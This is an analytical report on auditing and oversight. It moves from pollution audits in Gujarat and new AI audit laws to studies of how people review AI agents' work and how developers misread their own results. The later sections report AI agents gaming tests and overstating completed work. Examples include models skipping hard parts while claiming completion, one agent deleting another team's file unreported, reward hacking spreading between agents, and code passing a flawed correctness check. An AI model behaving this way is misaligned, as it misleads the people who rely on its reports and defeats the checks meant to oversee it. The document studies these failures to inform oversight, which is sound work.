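A new audit firm has to learn the client's business and systems, whereas a new partner at the same firm inherits the files and often the staff who prepared them. In a 2003 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, most large audit firms expected a compulsory change of firm to raise first-year costs by more than 20%. They had an interest in making the change look expensive, but some loss of knowledge is unavoidable. The European Union nevertheless adopted firm rotation for listed companies and banks, normally after ten years. On present evidence, changing the partner seems better value than changing the firm.

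### When a handover exposes a fault

A successor needs evidence that other people can verify. *Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) makes this point about loan officers. If the information about a loan is hard, such as payment records, managers can tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame when the loan goes bad. If it is soft, such as an impression of the borrower's honesty, managers can't tell, and both officers may neglect the loan. The successor also has to examine the evidence and understand it, which Kerviel's new manager did not do. Someone who takes over the review of an AI system's work and reads only the system's summaries would be in a similar position.

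The successor's independence doesn't last. In the Argentine bank, reporting bad news did no harm to an officer's career in the first six months with a company, but it did later, once the officer shared responsibility for the loan. An organization should therefore ask for a thorough examination soon after the handover. An early examination gives newcomers a motive to exaggerate the problems they inherit, but Hertzberg and colleagues found little sign that they did. New officers rarely downgraded a company, and their ratings predicted default about as well as their predecessors' final ones.

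Making the date uncertain may also help. The officers knew they were unlikely to be rotated in their second year, and in the study's model they delay bad news because the borrower might recover before anyone finds out. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest choosing at random whom to rotate, since officers who expected to move but stayed had disclosed just as much as those who moved. The bank would keep more of its officers' knowledge of their borrowers, though the study did not test random rotation.

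Rotation is least useful against mistakes that the successor shares, such as the weak grasp of futures among executives at Barings.

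## Who picks and pays the auditor: a trial in Gujarat and the new rules for AI developers

Rotating auditors also does little if the new auditor has the same reason to please the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, an environmental auditing firm could inspect the same factory for at most three years in a row, but false reports were common because the factory chose and paid the next firm too. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that took this choice away from some of the factories. The experiment is relevant to AI because the first American rules on auditing AI developers let the developers hire their own auditors.

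### A market for lenient auditors

Gujarat's High Court set up the audits in 1996, when government inspections seemed to be failing. Every year, each factory with a high potential for pollution had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to sample the wastewater and chimney gases. The auditor reported to both the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed suitable degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years, and the regulator could withdraw a certificate over an inaccurate report.

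In practice, a factory could shop around for an auditor who would report what it wanted. Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, which was probably less than it cost to take and analyze the required samples, so some auditors were presumably skipping measurements. Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the results were unreliable. The regulator reviewed the reports mostly as a formality, and factory owners asked the High Court to scrap the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up.

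Unlike the managers at Barings, the regulator had nothing obvious to gain from a clean report and did not trust the ones it received, but it could not tell which were false.

### What the experiment changed

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to study 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one.

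Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. If each visit has an independent one-in-five chance of being checked, an auditor who invents readings on ten visits has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every check.

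In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings.

They averaged Δ over the water pollutants and over the air pollutants, then averaged the two results to get each auditor's score. A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the colleges' on average. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the score mostly measures consistent bias, which was the main problem. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

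Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of the factories under the old system. They did not warn the auditors or send the results to the regulator. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports under both systems with independent readings.

### Reports just below the legal limit

For particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Under the old system, auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit and only 7% above it. The engineering colleges reported 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

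Clustering alone would not prove dishonesty. A factory might save money by cleaning its smoke just enough to comply, or officials might have set the limit at a level that most factories could narrowly meet. But in either case, the colleges' readings would also have clustered just below the limit.

A reading just below the limit satisfies the law without attracting attention. Leeson, Madoff and Kerviel all reported results good enough to look suspicious on their own, whereas each of these reports looked ordinary. The anomaly appeared only when someone compared many reports, so an overseer who investigates only astonishing results would have missed it.

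The colleges also found more very clean factories than the auditors did. An auditor who only wanted to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean factory look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues think it was cheaper to write down a safe number than to measure properly, so auditors probably filed false reports to save effort as well as to please clients.

### Fewer false reports and somewhat less pollution

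Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings under the old system were within the legal limits. Auditors reported another 29% as within the limits when the repeat readings were above them. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 16 to 31 points. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

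Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. So the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors, and the firms that filed false reports could evidently have filed more accurate ones. The Barings inquiries could never separate the effect of the managers' bonuses from that of their weak grasp of futures, but the Gujarat trial changed the incentives of firms whose skills stayed the same.

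An auditor who invents a reading presumably knows it is invented, so the trial is better evidence about corruption than about motivated reasoning. Auditors of company accounts or AI systems more often make judgments, which a fee could influence without the auditor noticing. Taking away the client's power to hire and fire auditors should help with both problems, but repeat measurements work best when there is a number to compare.

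In a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the drop was in water pollution. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the factories had a record of violations.

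The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest factories. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the factory's power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behavior only where a bad report had consequences. They also did not persuade more factories to take part, and about three in ten filed no report under either system.

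### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, pooled payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy together. There were too few factories to test them separately.

One clue is that the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. This was not a randomized comparison, so something else that changed at the same time could be responsible. Another clue is that auditors who had recently had a repeat reading at a factory under the old system also became more accurate at other factories under that system, perhaps because they realized that checks were possible there too.

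Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results. Duflo and colleagues estimate that measuring honestly cost about 26,000 rupees more per audit than not measuring, while the flat fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old price. Without checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money without measuring. The accuracy bonus was also too small, since moving from the bottom quarter to the top half earned an extra 17,500 rupees. Auditors probably also worried about losing future work or their certificates.

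Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on each other. Paying auditors from a pool achieves little if factories still choose them, and repeat readings achieve less if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. This is plausible, but it is theory, not a result of the trial. Someone who copied only the cheapest part of it would have no good reason to expect an 80% drop in false reports.

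The whole package cost about $1,300 per factory, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it produced benefits of about $7,300. They warn that the results might not last beyond two years, for example if the colleges started colluding with the auditors.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

On July 6, 2026, Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). It is the third state law of its kind, after those of California and New York, and the first to require an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement applies to developers that build the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Starting on January 1, 2028, each must hire an independent third-party auditor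 every year.

So the developer chooses the auditor and presumably pays the fee. According to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. That rule can hardly cover the fee, since no auditor could then be paid for the work. An auditor who owns no shares in the developer may still want next year's contract, and this was the problem in Gujarat.

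The rules on access look better. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must have appropriate experience and gets access to all necessary materials, subject to the developer's security and confidentiality requirements. A developer therefore can't legally show the auditor only a few favorable documents, although disputes may arise over which materials are necessary.

The audit mainly tests whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a bill-tracking page, lists the subjects that a framework must cover, including the assessment of catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, and risks from using models inside the company. Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. But the developer writes the framework, so it could make the audit easier to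 pass by promising less. Factories in Gujarat could not do this, because the state set the pollution limits. And if no procedure in the framework addresses systems that get good results by forbidden means, an auditor might find that a developer followed every procedure even though its system was doing this.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue.

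Officials who read the report may spot gaps in it, but they can't tell whether the auditor was lenient unless someone repeats part of the work. Repeating it should in some ways be easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model and its logs, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But if the law covered ten developers, repeating one audit in five would mean only two a year, so it would probably be better to repeat a random selection of tests from every audit.

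Federal rules might eventually replace the Illinois audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state agency must list federal requirements at least as strict as its own, and that there is a process for deciding when complying with them is enough.

### The White House accord: auditors by December 31

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business xAI signed a two-page accord, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company should have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives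 reports from the other three. The committee should also make sure the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted on December 3. They have until December 31 to hire an external auditor and form the internal team. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due by January 31, 2027, so some auditors may start work before they have a standard to audit against. The companies also aim to hold the first board committee meeting by January 31. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

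Auditors may have a more useful task under the accord than under the Illinois law. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they are to assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. An auditor who took that literally would look for misaligned actions, including profitable ones, as well as missing paperwork.

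But the accord creates no regulatory requirements, and Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. An auditor can therefore see only what the company agrees to show. The company's own directors check the audit, and even if they are independent of management, they answer to shareholders who gain when a model appears to work well. Société Générale's independent directors criticized the bank's controls only after it had lost billions.

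| System | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What can the auditor see? | Who checks the audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory | The factory, on three visits a year | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat, new system | Random assignment | A common pool | The factory, on three visits a year | Engineering colleges, which repeat a fifth of the readings |
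| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | All necessary materials, under the developer's security rules | A state agency and the attorney general, who receive the report |
| White House accord | The company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to show | A committee of the company's independent directors |

Some auditors worry about these arrangements. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a professional auditor, argues that without rules for auditors, those who do the work properly will lose business to those who don't. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, and both writers could profit from rules that favor established firms. Still, the loss of business that the commentary predicts is roughly what happened in Gujarat,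 where the going price for an audit fell below the cost of measuring anything.

### Should developers hire their own auditors?

A developer has to show an auditor its most valuable secrets, and it may share more with a firm it has chosen and trusts than with an assigned one, which might get only what the law requires. But a developer that can drop its auditor can also easily discourage awkward questions. Confidentiality rules can bind an assigned auditor just as well as a chosen one, and Gujarat's factories submitted reports at about the same rate whether they chose their auditors or had them assigned.

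Expertise is a more serious concern. The examiners who missed Madoff's fraud were independent of him but inexperienced, and an official who picks AI auditors might choose badly. Few outsiders know how to test the most advanced models, and learning how one company trains and monitors its systems takes time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor has to get to know a client. The state could also draw names from a list of qualified firms, as the researchers did in Gujarat, where more certified auditors volunteered than the study needed. If only three or four firms qualified for AI audits, a random draw would add little variety, but it would stop a developer from replacing an auditor who had criticized it.

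The best argument for letting developers choose their auditors is probably that auditors have reputations to protect. A large audit firm with many clients could lose all of them if it approved a system that later caused a disaster. Duflo and colleagues accept that this incentive is stronger in markets with only a few auditors, and they found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat. But false reporting was still widespread there, and Arthur Andersen failed as an auditor despite its valuable reputation.

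Reputation also protects the public only if bad audits are discovered. Dyck and colleagues' work suggests that most corporate frauds go undetected, and that auditors who expose one often lose the client soon afterward. An audit firm may therefore expect to lose business soon if it reports a fraud, but know that it might never be penalized for letting one pass. If a fault in an AI system benefits its owner, the chance that anyone later traces it to a careless audit could be even lower.

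One proposal would regulate auditors but still let developers choose them. According to DLA Piper, the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, would have the federal government license and oversee "independent verification organizations" that large developers would hire. A new Virginia law, SB 384, requires state officials to study a similar system. Licensing should exclude the least competent firms. However, Gujarat's auditors could already lose their licenses for inaccurate reports, and this was not enough to ensure accuracy. The value of the federal scheme would therefore depend on how closely the government checked the verification organizations' work.

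It seems best for developers to pay for audits but not choose the auditor, and for someone else to repeat a sample of the tests. This recommendation rests on one trial in an industry with numerical limits and standard instruments, so it is less certain than the size of the effect in Gujarat might suggest. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors.

### Employees and incident reports

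Audits take place once a year, and tips expose far more frauds at ordinary employers than external audits do. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of the people at AI developers who might come forward with tips. A developer may not retaliate against an employee who tells the authorities, or a manager with the power to act, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

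These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer who noticed that an AI agent's results were too good to be true would have to rely on other laws. SB 53 also offers no reward, and Dyck and colleagues found better evidence for rewards than for legal protection. Illinois has added internal whistleblower duties to the common template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

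Incident reporting, unlike an audit, relies on the developer to come forward. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, the state will also set up a way for the public to report incidents, which could help when the developer doesn't know about a problem or would rather not know.

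In October 2026 the federal government's AI task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the task force's first action to a case in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing.

The state laws mostly define an incident by the harm it does. SB 53's definition includes deaths and injuries caused by stolen models or by a loss of control, and Illinois and New York use very similar terms. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, a fault that might otherwise please the developer. But the deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A developer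 would almost certainly not have to report an AI agent that saved its owner money by avoiding a website's fee.

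## How programmers review code from AI agents that appears to work

The user who asked for an AI system's work is the first person with a chance to catch a fault in it. Auditors and regulators usually see the work long after someone has accepted it. The user of a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software on its own, is often a programmer who tries the result, runs some automated tests and moves on. If the work contains a silent defect, a fault that the visible checks miss, nothing prompts the programmer to look further.

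### An agent with planted faults

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted silent defects in an agent's code and recorded how 36 people reviewed it. All the participants knew at least basic Python. Six rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and seven advanced. Each completed six short tasks in which the agent wrote code directly into a file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit the code only once it passed automatic checks, and the instructions warned that these covered only basic functionality.

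In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect. In a billing task, for example, it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's total. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero, but the automatic checks did not include this case.

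Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and one further task produced no usable data. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks (79%) where they missed the defect. Their average rating was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one (4.12 versus 4.30 in the first half of the session, and 3.94 versus 4.22 in the second), so a manager would have learned very little by asking them whether they were sure.

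Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, though people who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Success varied even more by defect, from 75% on the billing task to 8% on one where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. The overall figure of 39% therefore describes these six defects and shouldn't be taken as a general rate for programmers.

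### Checks that could not reveal the fault

Most participants did not simply wave the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review of a silent defect got.

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
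| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop came between the first two stages. In 23 tasks, participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its code. These checks resemble turning over the 4 in the Wason card task, because they could confirm the programmer's belief that the code worked but were unlikely to disprove it. In another five tasks, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

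Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the defect as well as finding it, so the difference doesn't establish that five more minutes of review would have caught more defects. Participants also spent longer on the timetable task, which almost everyone got wrong (8.7 minutes), than on the billing task, which most got right (6.1 minutes). Asking reviewers to test every requirement would probably help more than asking them to take longer.

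Success rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants checked about as often as before, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they saw its effects. Before the last three tasks, they had learned how their first three solutions had done, and one said the result suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". The feedback, practice or both may have helped. People at work don't usually suspect a trap, so they might do worse than these participants.

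### Scrutiny after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less after a run of good results and paid attention again when something obviously went wrong. One recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

The order of the tasks allowed a rough test of this. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants caught 12 of 24 (50%). When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11 (9%). If order made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 5% of the time. A natural interpretation is that a failure makes people suspicious and a single success reassures them.

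The samples are too small to put much weight on this. The 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants caught 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session. If the failure had raised their vigilance and a success had then returned it to normal, the catch rate should have fallen back to around 39%. It fell to 9%, so luck, or something about those six people, probably played a part.

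The published figures are also inconsistent. The counts add up to 13 defects caught after a visible failure, but the overall rate of 40% for those 35 tasks implies 14. If the 14th caught defect belonged to the smaller group, that group's rate would double to 18%, and the difference would no longer be significant in a simple test on the counts. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, which seems right.

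### What the participants stood to gain

The experiment did not vary how much participants gained from accepting the code. Everyone was paid for taking part and could finish sooner by asking fewer questions. The experiment is therefore evidence that apparent success lowers scrutiny, but not that benefit does. Researchers could test the effect of benefit by paying only some participants a bonus for each piece of work they hand in.

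Without such a test, limited attention and limited skill are the simplest explanations. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem worth more effort. Another said they did not understand all of the code and relied on the tests. Some interviewees said they checked less when they were in a hurry. A programmer with a deadline gains from accepting finished work but also has less time to examine it, so either the benefit or the lack of time could explain why they checked less.

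Experienced professionals may behave similarly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers supervising coding agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They argue that oversight gets worse as people keep using agents, because people who delegate their work lose the practice they need to judge it. *Looks Fine to Me* can't show whether oversight declines this way, since it followed each person for only one session.

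### When reviewers know that the AI is sometimes wrong

People might check an AI system better if they are warned that it makes mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied scalable oversight, the problem of how people can check AI systems that know more than they do. They told participants that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, 192 people each answered four questions, each with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, and then answered again. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but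 they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and only 72 of the 192 (38%) ended up with the right answer, fewer than would be expected from tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40, about one in five of all participants, active questioning overcame the wrong answer, as the participant noticed a contradiction in the model's responses or worked out the right answer from them.

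The paper's title attributes this deference to confirmation bias, but much of it was reasonable. A person who knows no Lojban and hears that the model is usually right should mostly believe it. According to the study's statistical estimate, participants ended up giving the model's answer a probability of about 81%, only a little above the correct 75%. Someone who trusts a source the correct amount will still accept most of its errors if they have no independent way to spot them.

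Half of the participants first read an argument that the model had written for each of the two answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, though Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. The results fit the laboratory finding that considering the opposite outcome reduces bias, but they also suggest that a good argument for the wrong answer can mislead people when the model is right.

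Half of the participants also learned that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. The bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated their questions would become much more accurate, and nobody earned it. It rewarded skillful questioning but gave no one a reason to want the model's answer to be right. This study, like *Looks Fine to Me*, therefore does not test how benefiting from an answer affects people's scrutiny of it.

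In the second study, participants read long answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and checked them by doing research online. One group also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, the SEC's failed examinations of Madoff reassured some investors.

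Both studies used models that are now several generations old. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain may be harder for people to catch. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people working with the model probably succeeded partly because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

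### How often agents' work looks better than it is

The harm from weak review depends on how common defects are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, about half of the code that passed its checks at the first attempt was defective, which is presumably far above the normal rate. If instead 4% of an agent's work contained a silent defect and reviewers fixed 39% of these, about 2.4% of the accepted work would still be defective. One programmer might reasonably tolerate that, but a company that accepted 10,000 pieces of work would have about 240 undetected defects.

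In an April 2026 account, Redwood Research reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 regularly skipped parts of large, loosely specified tasks and then announced that it had finished. It tended to skip the trickier parts, where a gap would not be obvious, and its reports often included long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks. The later Opus 4.6 had the same problem to a lesser degree. When the researcher asked directly whether it had completed all the instructions, the model typically admitted at once that it had not. Asking takes little effort, so it is worth doing, though AISI found in tests that models were less forthcoming about attempted cheating.

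The researcher also tried using a second copy of the model as a reviewer. This helped in straightforward cases, but the reviewer sometimes accepted a misleading write-up, occasionally even when it had instructions to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. Runs that cheated achieved less but looked better, so a developer who picked the run with the best review might pick one that had cheated.

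Redwood's researcher suspects that training causes the problem, because graders reward work on hard-to-check tasks for looking good. The researcher sees a roughly 70% chance that the problem will be greatly reduced within a year on tasks of similar relative difficulty, but expects similar behavior to persist on tasks where human experts often disagree about what counts as good work.

Broader measurements now exist for cheating, though not for overselling. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five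 times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
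| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. The user who asked for more space would have got it, and only the other team would have had a reason to complain.

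The differences between the top and bottom of the table are too large to be chance, but the order among neighbors is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for a developer to improve a score without improving the behavior. Faisal notes that Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. So it has a milder form of the conflict of interest Gujarat's auditors had.

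These rates depend heavily on the tasks, so they don't measure how likely a given piece of everyday work is to be false. Kouremetis (2026) found much more cheating in *Every Model Cheats*, which tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity exercises and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but in some of those they cheated, for example by looking up a published solution online. They solved only 26.1% without cheating, so anyone who saw only the pass rate would have overestimated their ability by more than half.

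Kouremetis cites earlier audits of the same benchmark that found far less cheating, in 0.3% of logs in one audit and 3.4% of successful runs in another. Different models and definitions could explain some of the gap. Telling the models not to cheat, with a detailed list of forbidden behavior and a threat of automatic failure, reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% but made four of the models cheat more.

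Agents may also cheat more when they can see what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. A programmer who catches one agent's cheat may therefore also need to remove it from the record other agents can read.

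## Sakana, Google and Anthropic: how AI developers read their own results

An AI developer often writes the test, runs it and gains if the score is high. Unlike a programmer who receives an agent's finished code, it can also see how the test works, the model's written reasoning and the records of every run. Even so, Sakana, Google and Anthropic have each disclosed cases in which a result looked better than it was. This sample excludes companies that never noticed or never published such a mistake, so these three may well be more careful than most.

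### A hundredfold speedup

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrote the code for graphics chips (GPUs), which train and run AI models, and made common operations 10 to 100 times faster. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), the system had language models write new code for 250 operations from a public benchmark. It checked that the new code gave the same output as the original, and timed the versions that passed. It then showed the models up to five working versions, from slowest to fastest, and asked for a better one.

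Within about a day, outsiders who ran the published code found that some of it had passed the correctness check without doing the required computation. One timed a piece of code with a huge reported speedup and found it was about three times slower than the original. Lucas Beyer, a researcher then at OpenAI, pointed out that Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, and said this should have made the company stop and think.

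Sakana apologized for the oversight, explained that its system had found a flaw in the test that let some code avoid the check, and tightened the test. Later that year, several of the same researchers released a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench, which runs each program under more varied conditions, so code that works only in the original test is more likely to fail.

A weak test is the main explanation for the mistake. The search made the weakness worse because it kept the fastest code that passed, and code can run faster by skipping some of the work. But Sakana could have suspected the largest gains even without a better test, because most gains were modest. The median speedup was 1.34 times across all 250 operations and 1.52 times across the 186 where the new code was at least as fast as the old. The announcement emphasized the largest gains, which most needed checking.

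A startup has an obvious reason to lead with its most impressive numbers, but that doesn't show that the hope of publicity made anyone check them less carefully. Haste or trust in the test could have had the same effect. The mistake came to light quickly because Sakana had released the code along with the claims, so people with no stake in the speedups could run it themselves.

### When a large gain is probably an error

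Bayes' rule can show how suspicious a developer should be of a 100-fold gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of results are artifacts, meaning that a flaw in the test produced them. A 100-fold gain appears in 20% of artifacts but only 0.01% of sound results. The chance that such a gain is an artifact is

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.95.

Artifacts are rare in this example, but sound results with a 100-fold gain are much rarer.

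The same reasoning does not protect against small errors. If a gain of 1.5 times is equally common among artifacts and sound results, seeing one leaves the chance of an artifact at 1%. A faulty test that produces believable gains could therefore go unnoticed for a long time, as the Gujarat auditors' readings just below the legal limit did.

A large gain can also have a good explanation. One of the operations that Lange and colleagues sped up by at least 50 times was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, a table of numbers that is zero everywhere except along one diagonal. The obvious way to do this multiplies all the zeros too, so a program that skips them does far less work. Suppose that 5% of sound results on such wasteful operations show a 100-fold gain. The chance of an artifact is then only

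(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.04.

So it matters a great deal whether the developer can explain the gain. Kunda's work suggests that people who want to believe a result will settle for a weak explanation. The explanation about the zeros is a good one because anyone can estimate how much computation the new code saves and compare that with the measured speedup. An explanation such as "our system is brilliant" can't be checked this way because it would fit a gain of any size.

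Searching through many attempts makes artifacts more common among the winners. In the first example, 0.2% of all results are false 100-fold gains. If a system tries 100 independent versions of one operation's code, the chance that at least one shows a false gain of this size is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. That version will usually win, because the system keeps the fastest. A developer who tested a random sample of the attempts might conclude that the check was nearly perfect, and still publish a false result for almost one operation in five.

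### Less talk of cheating but more of it

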